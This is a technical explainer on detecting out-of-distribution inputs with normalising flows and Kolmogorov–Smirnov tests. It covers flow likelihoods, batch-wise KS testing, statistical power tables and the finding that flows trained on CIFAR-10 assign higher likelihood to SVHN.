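# Normalising flows and Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests for detecting out-of-distribution data

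## Out-of-distribution detection and normalising flows

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising inputs that do not come from the distribution behind a model's training data. A normalising flow seems well suited to this task. It is a neural network that uses ordinary training data to learn an exact probability density for every possible input, and an invertible map from each input to a code in a simple latent space. The density alone has proved unreliable for detecting OOD inputs, so researchers have turned to older statistical tools such as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test, which compares two distributions by the largest gap between their cumulative distribution functions.

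Most machine-learning models are built on the assumption that the data they receive in use come from the same distribution as their training data. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) call this the closed-world assumption in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*. It can easily fail in deployment. A food classifier given a selfie will label it as a food because it has no other labels, and a self-driving system may have to steer through a scene unlike anything in its training footage. In healthcare, a model can fail badly on unfamiliar data while reporting high confidence, as Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026) note in *The Signal in the Noise*. A detector placed in front of such a model lets the system abstain or pass the case to a human expert. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, mention subtler shifts, such as scans from a different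 hospital's machines, lane markings in a different city and speech in a different accent.

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector has to decide whether an input X comes from the training distribution or from some other distribution. Bomatter and colleagues add the condition that only in-distribution data are available at training time. This rules out training an ordinary two-class classifier, which would need examples of both kinds. The usual alternative is to give each input a score and apply a threshold, and the most important choice is how to compute the score. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) writes the score as a function s(x) and flags an input as OOD when s(x) reaches a threshold λ.

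Whether an input counts as out-of-distribution (OOD) depends only on the training set. A three-legged cat in a collection of cat photographs is unusual but still in-distribution, because it came from the same source as the rest. Li and colleagues separate OOD detection from anomaly detection on this ground, since an input from a low-density region of the training distribution does not show that the distribution has changed. An input can also look ordinary and still be OOD. Researchers distinguish covariate shift, where the classes stay the same but their appearance changes (photographs become cartoons), from semantic shift, where new classes appear. They further divide semantic shift into near and far OOD data. Near-OOD inputs closely resemble the training data in pixel statistics or content, which makes them hard for almost any score to detect.

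Many detectors take their score from a classifier, for example from the uncertainty in its label. Li and colleagues object that this measures the wrong thing, because a network trained only to tell cars from trucks may confidently label a dog a truck if the dog shares the features that separate the two. A generative model learns the distribution of the inputs themselves, which is at least the right thing to measure, though Li and colleagues think such models have their own limits.

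### One input or a batch

Jiang, Sun and Yu (2022), in *Revisiting Flow Generative Models for Group-wise Out-of-Distribution Detection*, define the task as deciding whether a test sample of m inputs came from the training distribution p or from some unknown distribution q. This is single-input detection when m = 1 and batch detection, which most papers call group-wise detection, when m is larger. Batch detection gives one verdict for the whole batch, assuming that all its inputs come from the same distribution.

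A batch can be anomalous because every member is odd, or because the members are odd only as a group. *Group Anomaly Detection using Deep Generative Models* (2018) illustrates both with pictures of cats. In a batch of tigers, the stripes make each picture anomalous. In a batch of rotated cats, each picture still has the features of a cat, but the features occur in an unusual mixture. A rotated cat is arguably a little odd by itself, so a numerical example that Jiang and colleagues constructed shows the distinction more clearly.

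A batch of inputs can contain evidence of a distribution shift that no test on a single input can recover. For example, the training data and the foreign data might both be Gaussian in the plane, centred on the origin with variance 1 in each coordinate, but with a correlation between the coordinates of +0.5 in the training data and −0.5 in the foreign data. The point (1, −1) is typical of the foreign data, but about one training point in seven lies at least as far out, going by the contours of the training density, so no sensible test would reject (1, −1) by itself. Two thirds of the training points have coordinates of the same sign, against one third of the foreign points, so a batch of a hundred should contain roughly 67 such points if it comes from the training distribution and 33 if it comes from the foreign one. With ten points the expected counts are about 7 and 3, and chance can obscure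 the difference.

In some applications, data naturally arrive in batches. Jiang and colleagues cite groups of collision events in particle physics and denial-of-service attacks spread over many sensors, and Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Out-of-Distribution Detection with Divergence Guarantee in Deep Generative Models*, add anomalous clusters of galaxies. But fraud, malware and patients' scans usually have to be judged one case at a time. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, also object that in most practical settings batches are not entirely in-distribution or entirely OOD. This objection is much stronger for a stream of user uploads, where a selfie may appear among photographs of food, than for a batch produced by a single instrument.

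### How a flow assigns a density

The mechanism is easiest to see with a single number in place of an image. Suppose the training data follow a Gaussian with mean 10 and standard deviation 2, written N(10, 2²). Subtract 10 from each value and divide by 2:

z = (x − 10)/2

The results follow a standard Gaussian, N(0, 1). The map is invertible, since x = 10 + 2z recovers every original value. z is the latent code of x, and the standard Gaussian is the prior, the simple distribution that the codes should follow.

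The density of x is the density of z, adjusted for the squeeze. An interval of length 2 on the x-axis maps to an interval of length 1 on the z-axis. Both hold the same probability, but on the x-axis it is spread over twice the length, so the density there is half as high. For example, x = 14 has the code z = 2, whose log-density under the standard Gaussian is −½ ln(2π) − 2²/2 = −2.919. Halving the density adds ln(½) = −0.693, so the log-likelihood of x = 14 is −3.612. The textbook formula for N(10, 2²) gives the same value.

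A normalising flow does this with images. It replaces the subtraction and division with a neural network f that maps an image x to a code z = f(x) and that a computer can run backwards. The change-of-variables formula, as Dinh, Sohl-Dickstein and Bengio (2016), in *Density estimation using Real NVP*, write it, is

log p(x) = log p_Z(f(x)) + log |det J(x)|

where p_Z is the prior's density and J(x) is the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of every coordinate of z with respect to every coordinate of x. The absolute value of its determinant is the factor by which f expands or shrinks a small volume around x. In the one-dimensional case that factor was ½. The two parts of the sum are the latent term and the volume term.

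Two properties of this formula matter for OOD detection. First, a smooth invertible map cannot change the number of dimensions, so a 32 × 32 colour image and its latent code both consist of 3,072 numbers. The flow does not compress the image or discard any information. Second, with a standard Gaussian prior, the latent term equals −½(z₁² + z₂² + … ) plus a constant, so it depends only on the code's distance from the origin. Shuffling the coordinates of z, or arranging them into a visible outline of the original picture, does not change the latent term.

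### Training by maximum likelihood

Training adjusts the network's parameters to maximise the average log-likelihood of the training images. In the toy example, suppose the flow is z = (x − m)/s, where m and s are learned. Apart from a constant, the average negative log-likelihood is the average of ½((x − m)/s)², plus ln s. The squared term falls as s grows, because a large s crowds all the codes towards zero, where the prior is densest. The ln s term rises with s and so penalises this crowding. With m = 10, the total is 2.000 at s = 1, 1.193 at s = 2 and 1.511 at s = 4, and its minimum is at s = 2, the true standard deviation. The same trade-off applies to a flow for images, but in thousands of dimensions. Moving the training images' codes closer to the origin improves the likelihood only if the gain in prior density outweighs the penalty for shrinking the space around the images.

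This objective does not include OOD data. A density must integrate to one, so raising it at the training images must lower it elsewhere, and those who use flows as detectors hope that it falls on OOD data. As Kirichenko and colleagues point out, the objective does not determine where the density falls, which depends largely on the design of the network.

After perfect training, the codes follow the prior if and only if the inputs come from the training distribution. Drawing a z from the prior and running the network backwards then generates a new sample with little computation. This also makes it possible to detect out-of-distribution data without using the likelihood, by checking whether the codes look like Gaussian noise.

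Pixel values in digital images are whole numbers from 0 to 255, so a continuous density could achieve an extremely high likelihood by concentrating in narrow spikes at those numbers. The standard remedy is to add a little uniform noise to every pixel. Kirichenko and colleagues note that, as a side effect, the same image gets a slightly different code on each pass through the flow.

### RealNVP, Glow and continuous flows

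For a general network, the computation needed to find the determinant grows as the cube of the number of dimensions. Flow architectures are largely designed to avoid this.

RealNVP, the design of Dinh and colleagues, is a stack of "affine coupling layers", each of which leaves one part of the input alone and rescales and shifts the other part by amounts computed from the first. If x₁ is the part left alone and x₂ the rest, the layer's output is

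y₁ = x₁,  y₂ = x₂ · exp(s(x₁)) + t(x₁)

with the multiplication running coordinate by coordinate. The functions s and t can be neural networks of any complexity, because nobody ever has to invert them. Given the output, x₁ is already known, so one computes s(x₁) and t(x₁) again, subtracts the shift and undoes the scaling. The Jacobian is triangular, and the logarithm of its determinant is just the sum of the values of s. Successive layers swap the roles of the two parts so that every pixel gets its turn. Some layers divide the image in a checkerboard pattern, which means that a pixel's scale and shift come largely from its immediate neighbours.

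*Glow* (Kingma and Dhariwal, 2018) keeps the coupling layers and adds two steps before each one. The first is a learned rescaling of every channel. The second is an invertible 1×1 convolution, which uses a small learned matrix to mix the channels at each pixel, whereas RealNVP only reordered them.

A continuous flow moves a point gradually from noise to data along a velocity field by solving a differential equation, rather than passing it through a stack of layers. Solving the equation backwards turns an image into its code. *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (2018) introduced the idea, along with a continuous version of the change-of-variables formula in which the volume term is a running total of how much the velocity field expands or contracts space along the path.

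Maximum-likelihood training of such a model is slow because every step has to simulate the differential equation and differentiate through the simulation. *Flow Matching for Generative Modeling* (Lipman, Chen and colleagues, 2022) proposed flow matching, which avoids the simulation by turning training into regression. Bomatter and colleagues use a version that draws a noise vector Z, a training image X and a time t between 0 and 1, forms the blend (1 − t)Z + tX, and trains the network to predict the direction X − Z from the blend and the time. *Flow Matching Guide and Code* (Lipman, Havasi and colleagues, 2024) describes flow matching's spread to images, video, audio and protein structures. Although this training does not maximise a likelihood directly, a solver can compute the flow's likelihood afterwards.

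### Measuring a detector

The usual measure of a detector is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the share of OOD cases flagged correctly against the share of in-distribution cases flagged by mistake, as the threshold λ varies across its whole range. The AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen OOD case scores higher than a randomly chosen in-distribution case. For example, if three in-distribution inputs score 1, 2 and 4, and two OOD inputs score 3 and 5, the OOD input scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. In a batch test, each case is a whole batch, so an AUROC for batches of ten is not comparable with one for single images.

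An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means guessing. Below 0.5, the detector tends to rate out-of-distribution (OOD) data as more normal than data from the training distribution. Flipping the sign of the score would turn an AUROC of 0.1 into 0.9, but someone with no OOD data cannot know that the sign needs flipping, and the flip would make the detector fail on other OOD data that it had ranked correctly. Jiang and colleagues therefore count every value below 0.5 as a failure.

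AUROC also does not set a threshold, which a working system needs. The threshold λ can be set using only in-distribution data, by choosing a tolerable false-alarm rate and placing λ so that scores for held-out in-distribution data exceed it at that rate. The number of out-of-distribution inputs the system will miss remains unknown until such inputs arrive.

Experiments in this field draw on a small number of public image sets. The counts below follow Jiang and colleagues.

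- **FashionMNIST:** 70,000 greyscale pictures of clothes and shoes, 28 × 28 pixels.
- **MNIST:** 70,000 greyscale handwritten digits, also 28 × 28.
- **CIFAR-10:** 60,000 colour photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes, 32 × 32.
- **CIFAR-100:** 60,000 colour photographs of the same kind and size, in a hundred classes.
- **SVHN:** 99,289 colour pictures of house numbers from Google Street View, 32 × 32.
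- **CelebA:** 202,599 photographs of celebrities' faces, usually shrunk to 32 × 32 for these tests.
- **LSUN:** scenes such as bedrooms, classrooms and kitchens, of which Jiang and colleagues use 10,000 test images, shrunk to 32 × 32.

"Trained on CIFAR-10, tested on SVHN" means that the flow was trained on CIFAR-10's training images, CIFAR-10's test images are the in-distribution cases, and SVHN's test images are the OOD cases. Swapping the two datasets gives a different flow and a different detection problem. When the datasets' image sizes differ, enlarging the smaller images blurs them, and a detector can then succeed by detecting the blur, so Bomatter and colleagues always shrink the larger images instead.

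## The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance and the sample it needs

A well-trained flow turns in-distribution images into codes that look like Gaussian noise. Checking whether a set of numbers really does look like Gaussian noise calls for a measure of how far a sample lies from a distribution. Andrey Kolmogorov and Nikolai Smirnov developed one in the 1930s. It works on cumulative distribution functions: F(x) is the probability that a draw from the distribution is no larger than x. A sample of n numbers has a counterpart, the empirical distribution function,

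F_n(x) = (number of observations ≤ x) / n

which is a staircase that climbs from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/n, one step at each observation. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) distance is the largest vertical gap between the staircase and the curve:

D = max over x of |F_n(x) − F(x)|

This is the one-sample form. The two-sample form puts a second staircase, built from another sample, in place of the curve.

We can compare the five values −0.8, 0.1, 0.4, 0.9 and 1.5 with the standard Gaussian N(0, 1) by finding the largest vertical gap between the sample's empirical distribution function, which is a staircase, and the Gaussian's cumulative distribution function, which is a smooth curve. The staircase is flat between observations while the curve keeps rising, so the largest gap must occur at an observation, either at the bottom or the top of the step.

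| Observation | Height of the Gaussian curve | Staircase just before | Staircase after the step | Larger gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | 0.212 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.212 |
| 0.1 | 0.540 | 0.2 | 0.4 | **0.340** |
| 0.4 | 0.655 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.255 |
| 0.9 | 0.816 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.216 |
| 1.5 | 0.933 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.133 |

The distance is 0.340, just before the second value. A standard Gaussian puts 54% of its draws below 0.1, and only one of these five lies there. That may look like a large discrepancy, but with five observations it means very little. The 5% critical value, which only one genuine Gaussian sample in twenty exceeds, is 0.563 for n = 5, and roughly half of all genuine samples of five have a gap of 0.340 or more. (The classic table, from Massey (1951), in *The Kolmogorov-Smirnov Test for Goodness of Fit*, has 0.565, with a stated error of up to 4 in the last figure.)

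### Why one table serves every continuous distribution

The distance depends only on the heights of the two curves, so stretching or squeezing the horizontal axis does not change it. One such stretch replaces every observation x with F(x). The five values become 0.212, 0.540, 0.655, 0.816 and 0.933, and the Gaussian curve becomes the straight diagonal of the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. The largest gap is still 0.540 − 0.2 = 0.340. If the observations come from F, and F is continuous, the transformed values are uniform. The distance therefore has the same null distribution (its distribution when the hypothesis is true) for a Gaussian, an exponential or any other continuous distribution.

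This argument requires F to be chosen without looking at the sample. Fitting F's mean and standard deviation to the sample moves F closer to the empirical distribution and shrinks the distance between them. Massey drew 100 samples of ten from a known normal distribution and fitted a line to each by eye on probability paper. After fitting, 5% of the samples exceeded a distance of 0.29, compared with 0.41 for a fixed F. A flow's prior meets the requirement because it isn't adjusted to the test batch.

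For large n, the probability that √n·D exceeds t approaches

2(e^(−2t²) − e^(−8t²) + e^(−18t²) − …)

Setting this to 0.05 gives t = 1.36, so the 5% critical value is about 1.36/√n. Massey uses this approximation above n = 35. At n = 5 it gives 0.608, which is stricter than necessary.

The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz bound turns the approximation into a guarantee. For every n and every distribution,

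P(D > ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

Dvoretzky, Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved this in 1956 with an unspecified constant in front, and Pascal Massart showed in 1990 that the constant can be 2. The right-hand side is then the first term of the series above, with t = √n·ε, so setting it to 0.05 gives 1.36/√n again. A threshold of 1.36/√n thus keeps the false-alarm rate at or below 5% even for tiny samples. The bound also shows how closely a sample approximates an unknown distribution. With at least 95% probability, the staircase from 100 observations stays within 0.136 of the true curve everywhere. Massey calculated that estimating a curve to within two percentage points everywhere, with 99% confidence, takes 6,643 observations.

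### How many observations a small difference takes

The critical value 1.36/√n shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving the detectable gap takes four times the data. Suppose the foreign data differ from a standard Gaussian only by a shift of the mean of 0.2 standard deviations. The two cumulative curves are furthest apart midway between the means, at x = 0.1, where their heights are 0.540 and 0.460. The true distance is therefore about 0.080, and the critical value falls to that level only at about n = 290.

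With 290 observations, the test has at least an even chance of detecting the shift. At x = 0.1, the gap between the staircase and the Gaussian curve is about as likely to be larger than expected as smaller, and gaps elsewhere can only add to the chance of rejection. Massey gives the general rule as n = (1.36/Δ)², where Δ is the true distance, and warns that the actual power is probably much higher than this lower bound. The KS test still compares well with the chi-square test, which loses information by sorting the observations into bins. With 300 observations, the smallest gap that each test is guaranteed to detect at least half the time is 0.079 for KS and 0.134 for chi-square. But a test of the mean alone would have an even chance of detecting the 0.2 shift with about 96 observations. Because the KS test responds to differences of all kinds, it is less sensitive to any particular one.

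The table below repeats this calculation for other sample sizes. The last column is the shift in the mean, in standard deviations, at which the true distance equals the critical value.

| Observations | 5% critical value | Shift in the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.563 | 1.55 |
| 10 | 0.41 | 1.08 |
| 20 | 0.294 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 0.136 | 0.34 |
| 290 | 0.080 | 0.20 |
| 3,072 | 0.025 | 0.06 |

Jiang and colleagues report their main results for batches of five and ten images. At those sizes, a single KS test on one number per image reliably detects only large shifts. The last row gives the number of coordinates in the latent code of one 32 × 32 colour image.

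For two samples of sizes n and m, the critical value is about 1.36·√((n + m)/(nm)). Detecting the 0.2 shift with equal samples takes about 580 observations in each. If one sample is far larger than the other, the larger one adds almost no noise. The critical value for ten test images against 50,000 training images is practically the same as for ten images against an exact curve. Comparing a batch with the training data instead of the prior therefore loses almost no sensitivity.

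### A score or a verdict

Comparing the KS distance with a critical value gives a test with a known false-alarm rate. The distance can also be used as a score, which only ranks cases from less to more suspicious. Jiang and colleagues use it this way, averaging the distances over many random projections and reporting the AUROC, which needs no critical value. Massey's table would not apply to their average, because distances computed from the same batch are related to one another, and their average does not follow the null distribution of a single distance.

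*Generative Models and Statistical Validation* (Diefenbacher, Palacios Schweitzer and Kasieczka, 2026), a review for physicists, separates the choice of a statistic from its calibration, which converts the statistic's value into a p-value (the probability of a value at least that extreme under the hypothesis). One can calibrate without a formula by pooling the two samples, shuffling the labels many times and recomputing the statistic each time. With plenty of data, a more direct method is to compute the statistic for thousands of pairs of samples that both come from the reference distribution, then set the threshold at the value that only 5% of the pairs exceed, as Grossi, Letizia and Torre (2024) do in *Refereeing the Referees*. A detector's operator can do much the same with held-out in-distribution batches.

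Those batches have to be the same size as the batches under test. The median distance is roughly 0.34 for Gaussian samples of five and about 0.08 for samples of 100, so a distance of 0.2 would be unremarkable for a batch of five but unusually large for a batch of 100.

In very large samples, the p-value becomes useless for ranking. *A Shortcut to Statistically Steady-State Turbulence with Flow Matching*, a 2026 paper on simulating fluids, reports only the distance because the p-value drops below numerical resolution at about 10,000 pooled values. For two samples of 10,000 values each, a distance of 0.3 gives a p-value below 10⁻³⁹⁰, which ordinary computer arithmetic rounds to zero. A distance of 0.4 also gives zero, so the p-values can't be used to rank the two distances.

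Diefenbacher and colleagues point out that a generative model never matches its target exactly, so any test will detect the mismatch once the sample is large enough. A one-sample test against the prior could then reject in-distribution data because the flow is slightly wrong. A threshold set on held-out in-distribution batches avoids this problem, since those batches pass through the same imperfect flow.

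### Weakness in the tails

The KS distance gives a gap the same weight wherever it occurs, but chance produces larger gaps near the median than in the tails. The standard deviation of the empirical distribution function at x is √(F(x)(1 − F(x))/n). For 100 observations, this is 0.05 at the median and 0.01 at the point with 1% of the distribution below it. The critical value of 0.136 is therefore 2.7 standard deviations at the median and almost 14 at the 1% point. An excess of observations in the lowest 1% would cause a rejection by itself only if at least 15 of the 100 fell there. The expected number is one, and chance puts five or more there in fewer than one sample in 200.

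Two related statistics add up squared gaps along the whole curve, where KS takes only the largest gap. The Cramér–von Mises statistic is

W² = n ∫ (F_n − F)² dF

and the Anderson–Darling statistic is

A² = n ∫ (F_n − F)² / (F(1 − F)) dF

The denominator in the Anderson–Darling statistic A² is n times the variance of the empirical distribution function. This variance is smallest in the tails, so a gap of a given size counts for more there, where chance is less likely to produce it.

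For the five values from the start of the section, W² is 0.125 and A² is 0.65, well below its 5% critical value of 2.49. Replacing the 1.5 with 6, a value that a standard Gaussian exceeds about once in a billion draws, leaves the KS distance at 0.340, because the largest gap is still at the second observation. W² rises only slightly, to 0.134, but A² rises to 4.13, far above its critical value.

Jiang and colleagues compared KS with Cramér–von Mises on latent codes and found that they performed similarly, with KS slightly ahead on the smaller batches. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, both did better than the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which required estimating a 20-bin histogram from 10 or 20 images. They chose KS because it suited their experiments, and acknowledge that other tests may work better for detecting differences in a particular part of the distribution. Their comparison did not include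 Anderson–Darling.

### More than one dimension

The KS distance compares distributions of single numbers and does not extend easily to vectors such as images. On a line, counting the observations to the left of x gives the same distance as counting those to the right, since the two shares add up to one. In the plane, a point has four quadrants around it. Counting the observations to the lower left can give a different largest gap from counting those to the upper left, and there is no reason to prefer either. Peacock, and later Fasano and Franceschini, proposed trying every orientation and keeping the largest gap. This is feasible in two or three dimensions, but in 3,072 dimensions the number of orientations has 925 digits.

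Searching for the maximum is also infeasible. On a line, n observations give n places to check, but in d dimensions the empirical distribution function can change at any of the n^d points of a grid. For ten colour images with 3,072 values each, that is 10³⁰⁷² points. A single table of critical values no longer works either, because the null distribution varies with the dependence between coordinates. Transforming each axis separately can make every coordinate uniform, but it doesn't remove that dependence.

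Justel, Peña and Zamar proposed a way around this last problem in 1997. They transform the first coordinate by its own distribution function, the second by its distribution function given the first, and so on. If the data come from the hypothesised distribution, this produces independent uniform numbers. A flow does something similar when it maps images to a simple prior, and Jiang and colleagues note that the 1997 test also works in a latent space. The test's exact algorithm covers only two dimensions, but there is an approximate version for more.

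Researchers who use KS tests with flows therefore reduce the data to plain numbers first. They have done so in three ways:

- **The log-likelihood of each input.** A batch of ten images gives ten numbers.
- **A random projection of each latent code,** its dot product with a random unit vector. A batch of ten again gives ten numbers for each direction.
- **The coordinates of a single latent code.** One image gives 3,072 numbers, enough for a sensitive test without a batch, provided that the coordinates behave like independent draws.

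Every reduction discards something, and two different distributions can look identical afterwards.

### KS distances and learned tests for checking generative models

Physicists who replace slow simulations with generative models must also check whether the generated data follow the right distribution. According to *Calorimeter Shower Superresolution with Conditional Normalizing Flows* (2026), earlier studies mostly compared histograms and summary scores, and it was often unclear whether a reported difference was more than chance. Grossi and colleagues treat the comparison as a two-sample test and consider two ways of applying KS to vectors. Mean KS averages the distance over the coordinates, while sliced KS averages it over random directions. Jiang and colleagues had used essentially the same sliced method on latent codes two years before Grossi and colleagues presented it as new in 2024.

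Sensitivity is measured by distorting a known distribution by increasing amounts until the test rejects it. *Comparing Generative Models with the New Physics Learning Machine* (Grossi, Letizia and Torre, 2025) adds a learned test to the comparison. The New Physics Learning Machine (NPLM) trains a classifier to separate the two samples and uses its output to estimate a likelihood ratio. The results below are for a mixture of five Gaussians in 20 dimensions, with 50,000 points in each sample, and lower values are better.

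| | Mean KS | Sliced KS | NPLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest random shift per coordinate at detection | 0.005 | 0.036 | 0.0025 |
| Share of values shuffled at detection | not detected | 2.3% | 0.15% |
| Seconds per test | 0.016 | 0.051 | 6.2 |

Shuffling the values within each coordinate destroys the correlations but leaves each coordinate's distribution unchanged, so mean KS cannot detect it. Sliced KS can, but on this mixture it is about seven times less sensitive than mean KS to shifts in the means. Grossi and colleagues rank NPLM best or second best in almost every case, though it takes 10 to 1,000 times as much computing time as the fastest test. Their ranking calls for some caution because Letizia, a co-author, helped to develop NPLM, but the paper also reports that NPLM's lead shrinks in higher dimensions.

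Such tests detect flaws even in good flows. Cappelli, Grosso and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Validate Generative Models*, trained a flow on 500,000 points from a four-dimensional mixture of Gaussians. NPLM measured a discrepancy of 0.4 standard deviations with 5,000 generated points and 5.9 with 40,000. *An end-to-end framework for uncertainty-aware validation of generative models* (2026) accounts for the disagreement within an ensemble of flows before testing it. A large ensemble then passed on a two-dimensional toy problem, but on a four-dimensional description of particle jets, the test still rejected the ensemble well before the test sample was as large as the training set. These studies use thousands of points in at most a hundred dimensions, so their rankings may not apply to ten images with 3,072 coordinates each.

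## The likelihood of one input as an anomaly score

A flow gives every input a density, so the obvious way to detect anomalies is to flag any input whose log-likelihood falls below a threshold. Christopher Bishop proposed this in 1994 so that a neural network could withhold its answer on unfamiliar inputs. The rule assumes that out-of-distribution inputs lie where the training distribution has low density, that the model's density is accurate there even though the model saw little or no data from those regions, and that density in pixel space measures normality. Researchers have challenged each assumption because the rule fails on images that people can easily tell apart.

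### House numbers under a model of animals and vehicles

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested the rule in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, using a small Glow trained on CIFAR-10's images of animals and vehicles. They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, the negative base-2 log-likelihood divided by the number of pixel values, so a lower figure means a higher density. CIFAR-10's test images averaged 3.464 bits and SVHN's house numbers averaged 2.389. Over an image's 3,072 pixel values, the gap of 1.075 bits adds up to about 3,300 bits, so a house number's density is on (geometric) average about 10⁹⁹⁴ times that of a CIFAR-10 image. A Glow trained on SVHN gives SVHN 2.057 bits, only 0.332 lower than the Glow trained on CIFAR-10 does.

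A Glow trained on FashionMNIST likewise assigned 2.958 bits to its own test images and 1.833 to MNIST's digits. Models of CelebA and of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, also assigned higher likelihoods to SVHN than to their own test images. The whole histogram of SVHN's likelihoods sits higher, so a few outliers did not cause this. Nalisnick and colleagues found the same reversal in two other kinds of generative model, PixelCNN (which predicts an image pixel by pixel) and the variational autoencoder. Averaging five separately trained Glows made almost no difference. The CIFAR-10 model assigned its highest likelihoods to images of a single flat colour, at 0.589 bits.

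Newer flows still have this problem. The table gives the AUROC of the likelihood score for two flows tested by Kirichenko and colleagues and two from 2026. One of the 2026 flows is a residual flow, an invertible network without coupling layers, which Kim and Yoon (2026) used in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*. The other is the flow-matching model of Bomatter and colleagues.

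| Flow | CIFAR-10, tested on SVHN | SVHN, tested on CIFAR-10 | CelebA, tested on SVHN | CIFAR-10, tested on CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealNVP | 0.060 | 0.984 | 0.063 | 0.560 |
| Glow | 0.055 | 0.991 | 0.064 | 0.529 |
| Residual flow | 0.026 | 0.997 | 0.016 | 0.635 |
| Flow matching | 0.105 | 0.980 | 0.179 | 0.496 |

The flow assigns SVHN images a high likelihood whichever of these datasets it was trained on. When it was trained on SVHN, this happens to be correct, so the detector looks excellent.

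The volume term alone does not explain why Glow gives SVHN a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10. It appeared to at first, because SVHN's latent term was slightly lower than CIFAR-10's, as one would hope, but its volume term was so much higher that the total was higher too. Nalisnick and colleagues then built a Glow whose volume term is the same for every image, and SVHN still had the higher likelihood.

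Several explanations have followed. They differ mainly on whether a perfect model of CIFAR-10 would make the same mistake.

### Typical sets

In high dimensions, data can be extremely rare near the point of highest density. Under the standard Gaussian prior in 3,072 dimensions, for example, the log-density peaks at the origin and falls by half the squared distance from it. The squared distance of a random draw is the sum of 3,072 squared Gaussian values, each averaging 1, so it is about 3,072, give or take 78. Nearly all draws therefore lie in a thin shell about 55.4 from the origin, where the log-density is about 1,536 nats lower than at the origin (a nat is the natural-logarithm counterpart of a bit). Draws concentrate there because the shell has far more volume than the region near the origin, as the volume available at distance r grows as r³⁰⁷¹. Fewer than one draw in 10⁴²⁴ lands within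 half the shell's radius of the origin.

The shell is the Gaussian's typical set, the region that holds almost all of the probability and where the log-density is close to its average. A follow-up by Nalisnick and colleagues, *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019), suggested that SVHN lies outside the typical set of a model of CIFAR-10, in a region with high density but negligible total probability. This would explain why the model never generates house numbers, even though it gives them high likelihoods. The idea also led to the typicality test, which flags likelihoods that are too high as well as too low. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Wang and colleagues, 2020) likewise argues that the failure of a likelihood test need not mean that the model is bad.

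Osada, Takahashi and Nishide (2024) found in *Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity* that the latent codes of SVHN's house numbers have lengths concentrated around 55.4, just like CIFAR-10's. The Gaussian picture therefore does not carry over literally, since it would put those codes well inside the shell. In Kim and Yoon's residual flow, however, the gap between a code's length and 55.4 separated SVHN from CIFAR-10 with an AUROC of 0.934. The same score reached only 0.378 on CelebA, so code length is not a dependable sign of out-of-distribution data either.

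Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, reject the typical-set account because it requires images of house numbers to occur, however rarely, in the distribution behind CIFAR-10. They would not expect one even in an infinite sample. They also prove that no test on single inputs can perfectly separate two overlapping distributions, but the unavoidable error can be negligible. For example, a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions overlaps everywhere with a Gaussian that has the same mean and half the standard deviation. Their draws lie about 55 and 28 from the origin, so a test of that distance would practically never be wrong.

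Their objection to the typical set itself is harder to dismiss. If a coin lands heads 75% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, which is about 850 billion times as probable as any particular sequence with 75 heads. Yet all heads is outside the typical set, which consists of sequences with close to 75 heads. Replacing one of the 75-head sequences in the set with all heads would give a set of the same size that is slightly more probable, but all heads would then count as normal and an ordinary sequence as foreign. The typical set therefore can't be the right boundary just because it is small and holds nearly all the probability.

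Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath also prove that for every score computed on single inputs, including scores based on typicality, there is some foreign distribution on which the score does no better than chance, even with a perfect model. For example, if we draw points from a two-dimensional standard Gaussian and flip the sign of the second coordinate wherever the two coordinates have opposite signs, the new points fill only two of the four quadrants. Each point stays the same distance from the origin, so its density under the original Gaussian is unchanged. The likelihood score and the single-input typicality score therefore both have an AUROC of exactly 0.5. A detector can only be good against particular kinds of foreign data, which its designer has to specify.

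### Predicting pixels from their neighbours

Kirichenko and colleagues look for the cause in how a flow assigns a high likelihood. A coupling layer with a large scale raises the volume term, but it normally also pushes the code far from the origin, which lowers the latent term. The layer can avoid this if it can predict the pixels it will change, because it can then subtract the prediction and magnify only the small remainder. An image therefore gets a high likelihood when some of its pixels are easy to predict from the others.

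Halving the prediction error adds roughly one bit per dimension to the log-likelihood. SVHN's lead of 1.075 bits is about what we would expect if the flow predicted SVHN pixels with slightly less than half the error it makes on CIFAR-10.

Neighbouring pixels are similar in almost any image, so what a flow learns about them from one dataset also applies to others. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a small RealNVP with the checkerboard pattern on FashionMNIST. Its layers accurately predicted the hidden pixels of MNIST digits, although the flow had not been trained on digits. The predicted scales were largest in the background and in large patches of one colour.

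Kirichenko and colleagues then replaced the checkerboard with a split into top and bottom halves, so most of a hidden pixel's neighbours were hidden too. The first layer predicted the bottom of a digit from the top poorly, but the second layer predicted the top from the bottom almost perfectly. The network had been trained on clothes, so it could not have worked out the top of a 7 from its stem. The first layer must have encoded information about the top half in the bottom half, where the second layer could use it. They call this co-adaptation, and it works on any image, including those unlike the training data.

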